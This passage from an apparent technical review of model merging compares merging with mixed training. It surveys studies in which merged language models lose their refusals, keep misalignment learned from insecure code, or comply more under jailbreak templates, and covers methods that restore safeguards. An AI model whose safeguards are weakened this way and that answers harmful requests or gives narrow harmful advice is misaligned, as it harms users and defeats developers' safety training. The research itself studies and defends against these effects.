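A harmful dataset that makes up 10 per cent of the training data need not have the same effect as a harmful parent with a mixing weight of 0.1. The bowl-shaped losses used earlier to compare merging with joint training show why. Put the harmful data's optimum at 1 and the harmless data's at 0, and suppose that joint training reaches the bottom of the combined loss. The result depends on how strongly each dataset constrains a given direction in weight space:

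| Direction in weight space | 10% of the data | Mixing weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the harmful data constrains it | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Both constrain it equally | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmless data constrains it nine times as strongly | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This fits the pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. Harmless chat data constrains how a model answers ordinary questions, so a small share of insecure code has little influence on those answers. The chat data contains few requests for Python strings, so the insecure code can have nearly its full effect on those prompts. Merging instead shrinks the harmful update by the same factor in every direction. Real fine-tuning usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the contrast should be weaker in practice than in the table.

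Mixed training also differs from merging because its effect can depend on the number of examples. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of examples from the German-speaking teacher could produce a high rate of German answers in a large dataset and none in a small one. The merge itself doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, because a mixing weight applies to a parent that has already finished learning.

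Merging and training on mixed data may produce similar behaviour on ordinary questions. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, broad misalignment was gone when the misaligned parent had a weight of 0.4, so it would almost certainly be absent at 0.1. GPT-4o trained on data containing 10 per cent insecure code also appears aligned on ordinary questions. The methods should differ on prompts that resemble the harmful data, such as those with the Python formatting instruction, but Zhou and Rodolà did not test any prompts of this kind.

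No published experiment appears to compare a 10 per cent share of the training data with a 10 per cent weight in a merge, using the same harmful and harmless data. The closest is Nadaf's comparison of joint training with merging, which had no clear winner and used only harmful data for both. The judged answers were also inconclusive, as the jointly trained model's rate of 26.9 per cent was not reliably higher than the 15.4 per cent average for models trained on a single dataset. A model trained on just two of the datasets, insecure code and bad financial advice, reached 41.0 per cent.

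## Experiments on merging safe and unsafe models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the weights, as any fine-tuning does. Merging can therefore weaken these refusals just as it can weaken a skill. Developers may not notice, because they usually merge models to gain a skill such as mathematics, and a mathematics test contains no harmful requests.

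### One poorly aligned parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first test of this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They merged Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model. Separately, they merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another general assistant, with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails collection and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label every answer as safe or unsafe.

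| Model | Mistral pair, safe answers % | Mistral pair, science accuracy % | Llama pair, safe answers % | Llama pair, biology accuracy % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, manual search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, tuned on specialist data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, tuned on specialist and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

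The specialists' weak safeguards affected the two merges unequally. With settings found by manual search, the Mistral merge gave safe answers 72.7 per cent of the time, below its parents' average of 78.2. The Llama merge scored 89.3, far above its parents' average of 73.1, so the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for that pair. Hammoud and colleagues picked each merge for its accuracy in the specialist field, so other mixing weights might have kept more of the safeguards.

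Automatic tuning made the merges less safe. Hammoud and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of mixing weights and settings, keeps the best and tries variations on them. When they scored the candidates only on questions from the specialist field, the Mistral merge became less safe than either parent. After they added a third parent, WizardMath-7B, the merge gave safe answers only 49.1 per cent of the time with TIES and 48.3 per cent with DARE-TIES, compared with 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 per cent for the three parents.

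Their remedy is to add safety data to the search. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the parents answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then looks for the merge with the lowest value of

loss on refusals + 0.3 × loss on specialist answers

using 1,000 examples of each kind. The examples only guide the choice of mixing weights and settings, and no further training takes place. This brought the Llama merge to within 2 points of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and raised the three-parent merges to 76.6 and 81.1 per cent. The two-parent Mistral merge only got back to its parents' average.

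Part of the improvement may be specific to the classifier, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and judged the final answers. The quality of the specialist data also affected the score. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated specialist questions with real ones, the Llama merge's score rose from 79.8 to 89.7 per cent without any safety data.

### Later tests with other parents

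Other researchers have confirmed that a merge can be less safe than both parents. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model. The parents complied with 54.8 and 46.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while their TIES merge complied with 62.0 per cent. On a second test, SORRY-Bench, the figures were 53.1 and 69.6 per cent for the parents and 79.8 per cent for the merge.

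In these experiments, the merge rule greatly affected how often the merged model complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 21.5 per cent of the HarmBench requests and a code model with 61.3 per cent. A merge of the two complied with 45.0 per cent under TIES, 38.0 per cent under task arithmetic and 17.3 per cent under Model Stock.

Ma, Liu and colleagues propose a rule that keeps only the weights that matter in both the base model and the parent, and drops any that matter to more than one parent. It cut the Mistral merge's compliance to 16.0 per cent. But the merge solved only 50.3 per cent of GSM8K's mathematics problems, about the same as Mistral-7B-Instruct (50.2) and far below the mathematics parent (75.4).

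The damage also depends on how robust the safeguards were before the merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models by adding either a harmless mathematics adapter or the update of an uncensored model to three instruction-tuned models. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20 and 17 per cent of HarmBench requests. The uncensored update raised these rates to as much as 61 and 54 per cent, while the mathematics adapter lowered them at every mixing weight. Most of this apparent reduction came from how the classifiers judged requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B complied with 48 per cent of requests before merging and with 51 to 65 per cent after either update.

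Unlike in *LED-Merging*, the four merge rules in this experiment gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. This is expected because each merge added only one update, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve and averaging was the same as task arithmetic.

### Adding a safety update at full strength

If merging can dilute safeguards, it can also supply them to a model that lacks them. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose a method called MergeAlign. It takes a specialist and a general assistant that both come from the same original model θ₀, and adds both updates in full:

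θ = θ₀ + τ_domain + τ_alignment

They applied this to medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source of the alignment update. For comparison, they used DPO and a related method, ORPO, to train the specialist models to prefer safe answers. Each safety score in the table is the share of a model's answers to 3,021 BeaverTails prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged safe.

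| Model | Medical accuracy % | Medical model, safe answers % | Financial accuracy % | Financial model, safe answers % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama-3-8B | 51.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Specialist with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| Specialist with DPO | 59.5 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
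| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign matched the safety of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and nearly matched the specialists' average accuracy, but accuracy on some individual tests changed more. On a set of questions about financial reports, it fell from 74.4 per cent for the specialist to 67.6 per cent for the merged model, while on a test of sentiment in financial news it rose from 65.6 to 74.3 per cent.

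The comparison with further training is less informative. Thakkar and colleagues trained small adapters on 7,000 examples, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's full alignment process. Training all the weights with ORPO raised the medical model's safety score to 89.6 per cent. The results show that merging with a model that already has good safeguards works better than a small amount of new safety training. This is useful to a developer with little computing power, but it doesn't show that merging is better than training in general.

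Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP was less safe because interpolating all the weights causes more interference. A simpler explanation is that their SLERP merge included only about half of the alignment update on average, since it took the first and last layers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the middle layers from the specialist, with a gradual shift in between. Performance also fell when they reduced the strength of the two updates in MergeAlign.

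MergeAlign failed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the merged model was worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. The size of the update may also contribute, since Wang found a steep rise in loss between a smaller Qwen base model and its mathematics version. But Wang found the same rise for the code version, and MergeAlign worked on Qwen's code model.

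More selective merging may avoid this conflict. *ReasonAny* (2026) describes merges of a reasoning model and a safety-trained model with 14 billion parameters. A plain average of their weights solved 50.6 per cent of GSM8K problems, while the reasoning parent solved 86.4 per cent. A merge that selected which weights to take from each parent solved 85.4 per cent and matched the safety parent on a test of harmful requests.

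### Repairing only some layers

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards as well. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair this by merging only the layers that seem to have moved away from safe behaviour:

1. Train a second adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers. This is the safe adapter.
2. For each layer, subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, and call the difference V.
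3. Compute the cosine ρ between the layer's fine-tuning update ΔW and CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Multiplying by C emphasises the directions that alignment training changed most.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, replace the layer's update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe. Leave the other layers alone.

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with α at 0.7 or 0.8, so the merged layers kept most of their fine-tuning. The method merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

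The formula for ρ can't detect whether an update opposes the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign that the update is perpendicular or opposed to it. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, which leaves the cosine unchanged. An update equal to −V would turn an aligned layer back into the unaligned one, yet it gets the same score as an update equal to V. This flaw may not matter much in practice. *AsFT* (2025) reports that updates from harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and that the model stayed safe over much larger moves along that direction than along harmful ones.

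Djuhera and colleagues tested four models, each fine-tuned separately on school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical questions (PubMedQA). They compared SafeMERGE with four other safety methods. SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data, RESTA subtracts the update of a deliberately harmful model, RESTA-Instruct merges in the original aligned model, and SafeLoRA projects the fine-tuning update onto the alignment directions. The table shows two of the eight combinations of model and dataset. "Harmful" is the share of answers to the DirectHarm prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

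| Model | Llama-3.1, mathematics accuracy % | Llama-3.1, harmful % | Llama-2, medical accuracy % | Llama-2, harmful % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8 | 11.3 | 55.2 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 | 72.6 | 12.5 |
| SafeInstruct | 77.4 | 12.5 | 71.2 | 12.2 |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 | 57.1 | 5.8 |
| RESTA-Instruct | 77.1 | 13.5 | 64.5 | 8.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 71.4 | 10.7 |
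| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 72.2 | 8.1 |

SafeMERGE had the lowest rate of harmful responses of the five repairs in six of the eight combinations and tied for the lowest in a seventh. In the eighth, Llama-2 on medical questions, RESTA was safer but lost nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. SafeMERGE also beat SafeInstruct, a form of data mixing. This result favours merging more clearly than the study by Aakanksha and colleagues, where only half of the merges reduced harm more than the data mixture did.

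These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Djuhera and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold and α on the same tests they report. Their evidence for selecting layers by cosine is also odd. When they used distance instead, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1 per cent, far below its level before fine-tuning, which the choice of layers alone is unlikely to explain. TIES worked worse than averaging in this method. In seven of the eight combinations, it returned the model to near its original performance or made it more harmful than averaging did.

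### Merging an instruction-tuned model with its base

Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, so some developers partly undo it. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with their base models, mostly using SLERP. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

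On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemma-3-12B had a calibration error of 0.02 before instruction tuning and 0.53 after it. An equal merge of the two versions had a calibration error of 0.27 and an accuracy of 44.1 per cent, higher than both the base model (42.4) and the instruction-tuned version (39.8). But the merge was worse at following instructions, scoring 47.5 per cent compared with 77.1 for the instruction-tuned version.

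They also ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. ToxiGen concerns hateful language, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and a lower score is safer.

| Weight of instruction-tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
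| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The toxicity score fell steeply as soon as the merge included a little of the base model. At a weight of 0.9, Gemma had lost about two thirds of its gain from instruction tuning, and Qwen had lost all of it. Gemma's instruction-following score fell only from 77.1 to 76.2, so a developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the loss.

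Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that any merge of a base model with its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but their results don't support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges scored higher than both parents, as did the Qwen merges from a weight of 0.4 upwards. The differences are small, and neighbouring merges answer the same questions, so this isn't strong evidence that the merges are more dangerous. But a merge's behaviour need not lie between that of its parents, as the Mistral merges had already shown.

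The argument also relies on the claim that a merge gives malicious users nothing new because the base model is already public, but the merge is better at following instructions. The base version of Gemma follows 19.4 per cent of the test instructions and the merge at 0.9 follows 76.2 per cent, so the merge could be more useful to someone with a harmful request. Neither safety test measures whether the model refuses such requests.

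### Why the results differ

A safeguard survives averaging more easily if both parents have it, for the same reason that misalignment survived in merges of two misaligned parents. This fits the finding that a mathematics adapter trained on a well-protected Qwen or Llama model did little harm. If the specialist comes directly from an original model without safeguards, an equal average halves the safety update. MergeAlign avoids this by adding the updates instead of averaging them.

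The sizes of the updates also matter. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, so it dominated merges that weighted the two equally. The merged models refused 81 to 85 per cent of adversarial prompts, close to the refusal model's 88.0 per cent, but their grading accuracy was at most 12.9 per cent, down from the grading model's 77.0 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade.

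Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of training data, which made the largest changes in the refusal update much rarer. Grading accuracy was still at most 10.5 per cent under three of the four merge rules. With DARE-TIES it rose to 20.0 per cent, but the refusal rate dropped to 29.2 per cent, about the same as the original model's. The size of the changes therefore influences which behaviour survives, but reducing the imbalance didn't preserve both grading accuracy and refusal.

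Small changes in the mixing weight may have large effects if safety has a sharp boundary. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that aligned models stay equally safe under small random changes to their weights, and called the range of weights where this holds the safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as collapsing with little warning at the edge of the basin. The fall in toxicity scores at a mixing weight of 0.9 doesn't fit a flat region around the aligned model, but merging moves the weights towards the base model rather than in a random direction, and ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal.

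Harm measures differ so much that a model can count as safe in one study and unsafe in another. Hammoud and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as their well-aligned parent model, and it answered 91.5 per cent of BeaverTails prompts safely. In the two studies that used HarmBench, versions of the same model complied with about half of the harmful requests. Classifiers also disagree. Ma, Shi and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 with human labels on 100 answers. HarmBench's classifier agreed well with the labels (a kappa of 0.78), while Llama Guard 3 agreed only moderately (0.42) and gave harm rates 10 to 40 points higher. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, an unaligned Llama-2 model appeared safe when given the chat version's prompt format, because it repeated the safety instructions in the prompt and a keyword detector counted this as a refusal.

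The choice of prompts can also hide specific weaknesses. General questions would miss the narrow harmful advice that outlasted broad misalignment in Zhou and Rodolà's merges, and fixed requests miss weaknesses that appear only when someone disguises the request. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama models merged with the mathematics adapter looked about equally safe on HarmBench's fixed prompts. With published jailbreak templates, the Qwen merges complied 66 to 76 per cent of the time and the Llama merges 22 to 24 per cent. Merging probably didn't cause this weakness, because the original Qwen model's compliance also rose from 24 to 48 per cent under another attack.

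## Evidence from publicly released models and developers' reports

In most experiments so far, researchers either trained the parents themselves or picked a few public models by hand. When they train the parents, they usually give each one a distinct task and use the same settings throughout. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters that were trained without such coordination. Their training data is often poorly documented, their tasks overlap or conflict, and many perform worse than the model they started from. Merging them tests whether the technique can reuse models that nobody designed to be combined.

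### Twelve public versions of each base model

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) covers twelve public fine-tuned versions each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They include a home-automation assistant, a theorem prover, Italian and Japanese models, and a model that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*. The Llama 3.2 3B set is somewhat less random than the others because five of its versions come from MergeBench, a benchmark built for research on merging.

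For each base model, the researchers drew 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten versions and merged each group, then merged all twelve versions together. They scored every merge by its average accuracy on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

They compared task arithmetic, TIES and TSV with three other rules. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the parents. With N parents and a typical angle θ between their updates, the fraction is

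t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

so the merge stays closer to the base when the parents disagree more. The other two rules use the fact that any matrix splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Iso-C combines the updates and then sets all the singular values to their mean. Subspace Boosting, which works on top of another rule, raises the weaker singular values to a minimum level.

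The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Parents | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | TSV | Iso-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.02 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.06 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
| 6 | +0.74 | +0.18 | +0.09 | −2.04 | −1.97 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 | +0.10 | −2.00 | −2.70 |
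| 10 | +0.93 | +0.17 | +0.11 | −2.14 | −3.73 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.1 points below it. With task arithmetic, 49 per cent of merges of two versions beat the base, as did 88 per cent of merges of four and all 184 merges of six or more. These results are far from independent, because the merges share many of the same versions. Any two merges of ten of the twelve versions, for example, have at least eight in common. The gains are also small, about 1 point on a base score of 55.3 per cent.

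The method Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic is a plain average, because their software divided the summed updates by the number of parents. When they turned this division off, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the scale. The averages also follow the floor-plus-A/k pattern found with controlled parents. A curve of that form through the results for one and twelve parents comes within 0.15 points of all the other results.

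Adding Subspace Boosting to averaging was risky with few parent models. Two-parent merges lost 4.5 points on average. Merges of all twelve parents gained 1.1 points, about the same as with averaging alone.

### Distance from the base model

Hitit and colleagues explain these results by how far each merging rule moves the weights. The public versions' updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, so averaging them produces a much smaller update. The average of n perpendicular updates of equal length is 1/√n as long as each one, or 29 per cent with twelve parents. The merges made by averaging, TIES and Model Stock generally lay within a distance of 50 from the base model. TSV and Iso-C merges often lay 100 to 300 away, and further still for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Merges further from the base tended to be less accurate, which suggests that the TSV and Iso-C merges had left the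 region of low loss around it.

Distance from the base model explains the damage from merging better than the gains. Model Stock also stays close to the base but gains almost nothing, probably because it stays too close. With twelve parents and a cosine of 0.01 between their updates, its formula gives t = 0.11, so the merge includes only 11 per cent of the average update. The TIES merges were weak as well. The researchers ran TIES at a scale of 0.1 because accuracy fell steadily as the scale rose from 0.1 to 1.9.

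The distances also cast doubt on the comparison with Iso-C. Iso-C sets all the singular values to their mean, which can't make an update longer. For example, a matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has length √(4² + 2²) = 4.47, and replacing both values with 3 reduces it to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. Yet the Iso-C merges lay several times further from the base than the averages did, probably because Iso-C started from the sum of the updates, which is twelve times as long as the average when there are twelve parents. The published tests of different scales cover averaging and TIES but not TSV or Iso-C, so some of the losses may come from using too large a scale rather than from the merging rules themselves.

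Hitit and colleagues attribute the failures to parent models with conflicting or unclear roles. To test this, they merged three mathematics and three medical versions of each Qwen model. With most merging rules, the merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three versions alone. But this compares one merge with another, so the scores would also match if both merges had stayed close to the base model and kept little of their parents' skill.

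### The best single parent

A developer with twelve fine-tuned versions could also test each one and keep the best. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was unusually strong, scoring 59.0 per cent against 56.9 for the base model. No average of four or more versions beat it, and the average of all twelve scored 0.6 points lower. For the other three base models, Hitit and colleagues report that every average of six or more versions beat the best single version.

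That second result is unreliable because the version used for comparison can't have been the best one. For Qwen3 4B it scored 54.5 per cent, but nine of the twelve individual versions in the same table scored higher, and three of those beat the base model's 55.3. The Llama 8B result isn't affected in the same way, since a stronger comparison would only increase the merges' deficit.

The 16 benchmarks also don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Each of the four pools contained at least one "abliterated" model, meaning one modified to remove its refusals, and the Llama 3B pool also had one trained for safety. A merged model could therefore score higher on average while being more willing to answer harmful requests.

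### Recycling 958 public adapters

In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) used a much larger pool of adapters to improve a model on one chosen task at a time. They started with the public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most adapters on Hugging Face. They kept those with a licence, a standard design and a safe file format, and removed files with defects such as invalid weights. This left 958 adapters, with ranks from 4 to 512. Most contributors supplied only one or two adapters, but one contributor supplied 99.

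The researchers had 62 target tasks, including science questions, mathematics and tweet classification. For each task, they limited adaptive merging to 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for validation. This method trains the adapters' mixing weights but leaves the adapters unchanged. Their version selects the 30 adapters that score best on the task and learns a separate mixing weight for each adapter in each weight matrix. If the adapters cover all seven main matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, this means 30 × 32 × 7 = 6,720 adjustable numbers. Adaptive merging is therefore closer to fine-tuning than the merge rules discussed so far are.

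Anyone with 100 examples can also train a new adapter on them. Liu and colleagues used this as a baseline and also tried adding the new adapter to the merge. Average accuracy over the 62 tasks was 46.7 per cent for the unmodified model and 65.7 per cent with the new adapter alone.

| Method | Public adapters only, % | With the new adapter, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 30 random adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
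| Average of all 958 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| TIES, 30 random adapters | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| LoraHub (one learned weight per adapter) | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging (one learned weight per matrix) | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2 | 67.5 |

Adaptive merging of public adapters raised accuracy by 18.5 points, but a new adapter trained on the same examples did slightly better. Combining the two added only another 1.8 points.

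Little of that last gain came from what the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues replaced the 30 adapters with random numbers of the same typical size, kept the new adapter and retrained the mixing weights. Accuracy was 67.2 per cent, so random numbers accounted for 1.5 of the 1.8 points. They suspect that adaptive merging works as regularisation, meaning that it stops the model from fitting its few examples too closely. If so, it does this better than stronger dropout or weight decay, two standard forms of regularisation, with which the new adapter reached at most 65.9 per cent.

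The choice of adapters did matter when the new adapter was absent, as adapters selected by their scores on the task beat randomly chosen ones. It also mattered when the pool contained closely related adapters. Liu and colleagues made such a pool from the new adapters they had trained for the other 61 tasks, and merging with these helped more than merging with public ones. As they left out the 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 most useful adapters for each task, the advantage shrank until the merges did no better than merges with random numbers. Skills evidently can transfer through merging, but mostly between closely related adapters, and a random collection of almost a thousand adapters rarely contained one closely related to a given task.

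The results were similar for Qwen3-4B with 1,956 public adapters, where the best merge scored 68.1 per cent and a new adapter alone 66.8. The exception came when the researchers had only ten examples per task. A merge of public adapters then scored 57.8 per cent, compared with 54.6 for a new adapter, and real adapters beat random numbers. Recycling may therefore be worthwhile when there are too few examples to train on. (The same table also lists the unmodified model at 57.8 per cent, which would mean that the merge had gained nothing. But this is the Qwen model's score, so it may be there by mistake.)

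### Developers who merge their own specialists

A company that trains all its own parents can avoid many of these problems. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, explains in *Command A* (2025) how it built a model with 111 billion parameters this way:

1. Fine-tune the original model to follow instructions.
2. Train six copies of the result, specialising in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual text, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. Average their weights.
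3. Train six copies of that average with reinforcement learning or preference data, again one per speciality, and average those.
4. Train the merged model further on human preferences, which Cohere calls polishing.

Cohere set the mixing weights by hand and by trying small changes around the best candidate. It also tried SLERP and task arithmetic but found no significant improvement. Giving a specialist model more weight usually improved performance in its own field, but the loss in other fields was "much less predictable". The team made merges that left out one specialist at a time to find those that harmed the others. Some of these conflicts came from small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' data. Cohere addressed them by training each specialist on a little data from the other fields, which gives a merge some of the benefit of data mixing. The team concluded that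 keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each one as strong as possible.

The merged model scored 1.8 per cent below the specialists on average, and most measures stayed within 2.5 per cent of the best specialist. Large changes in the mixing weights changed performance in a field by only 2 or 3 per cent, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything. These results are much better than those for public models, where merges collapsed, perhaps because of the model's size as well as the specialists' shared starting point and data.

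A 1.8 per cent drop in score can remove a large share of a specialist's improvement over the common starting model. If the starting model scores 75 and the specialist scores 80, a merge 1.8 per cent below the specialist scores 78.6 and has lost 29 per cent of the improvement. An average can also combine losses on some tests with gains on others. Cohere's code specialist scored 64.6 per cent at translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, while the final model scored 55.7 per cent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, the specialist scored 23.4 per cent and the final model 26.8 per cent. The polishing stage may have contributed to both differences.

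Testing the merges took Cohere more resources than making them. It tracked about 500 measures during development and describes evaluation as a significant bottleneck, because every candidate has to answer all the test questions. It also warns that combining specialists "does not guarantee the final model's alignment with human preferences". The polishing stage is meant to address this and to repair faults that merging introduces. A few steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate brought many measures up to or above the specialists' level.

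Cohere's safety results are for the finished model, which was polished after the merge, so they don't show how much of the safety specialist's behaviour remained after the averaging. Without a system prompt, the finished model answered safely 70.4 per cent of the time on prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content, compared with 30.2 per cent for the company's previous large model. Its rate ranged from 61.2 per cent for self-harm to 89.7 per cent for violence and hate.

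*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar method for a company's internal model. The developers trained three copies of one model with reinforcement learning, one for following instructions, one for calling software tools and one for general use. Long training in one field had made each copy worse at general tasks, so none was fit for use alone. The developers used SLERP to merge the instruction and tool copies, with a share t₁ for the tool copy, then merged the result with the general copy at a share t₂. Since SLERP on full weights is almost a weighted average, the instruction, tool and general copies have shares of about (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂), t₁(1 − t₂) and t₂ in the final model. The developers chose t₁ and t₂ by testing a grid of values.

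The developers' merged model occasionally made errors in JSON, the exact format its tool calls had to follow, which could matter a great deal in daily use. They tried to fix this with a short round of fine-tuning, as Cohere did. Separately trained parent models can each produce valid calls in slightly different ways, so an average of the two may be less reliable than either.

### Training one model on the specialists' outputs

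Several developers' reports from 2026 describe training specialists separately but combining them without averaging their weights. They use on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from the specialists, its teachers, by correcting its own answers. The student writes an answer, the teachers calculate the probabilities they would have given to each next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to theirs. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gives the loss as

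loss = w₁·KL(student ‖ teacher₁) + … + wₙ·KL(student ‖ teacherₙ)

where the weights w reflect the importance of each teacher. KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

with the sum taken over all possible next tokens. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.51 nats. It is zero when they agree.

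DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for one student. It says that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with weight merging and with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but it bases this on common experience, not an experiment. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, favours separate training on the grounds that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile updates that may compete, and that training on one field after another can make the result depend on the order.

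*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why its developers, who had twelve specialists, did not fine-tune the student on answers the teachers had already written, although this would have been simpler. A student that sees only good answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which can build up over a long answer. However, distillation on the student's own answers takes more computing resources. The twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and do not all fit in the processors' memory, so the system loads whichever one it needs. *Motif 3* (2026), which had seven specialists, reduced the resources needed by using the teacher's probability only for the token the student had chosen. DeepSeek compares all the probabilities, because estimates from a single token are noisy and often make training unstable.

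Merging and distillation can also work together. The five image-and-text specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) come from one base model, so developers could merge or distil them. Each was best in its own field and behind the others elsewhere. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts the student from a merge of the specialists, then distils the specialists into it using questions that a specialist can answer but the student can't. With six specialists, the student recovered 97.0 per cent of their average gain, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best earlier method. In a second test, with five fields, the gap was much smaller, with 97.5 per cent recovered compared with 94.1 per cent. Unlike Cohere's 1.8 per cent, these figures measure the gain over the starting model, so they show more directly how much of the specialists' training survived.

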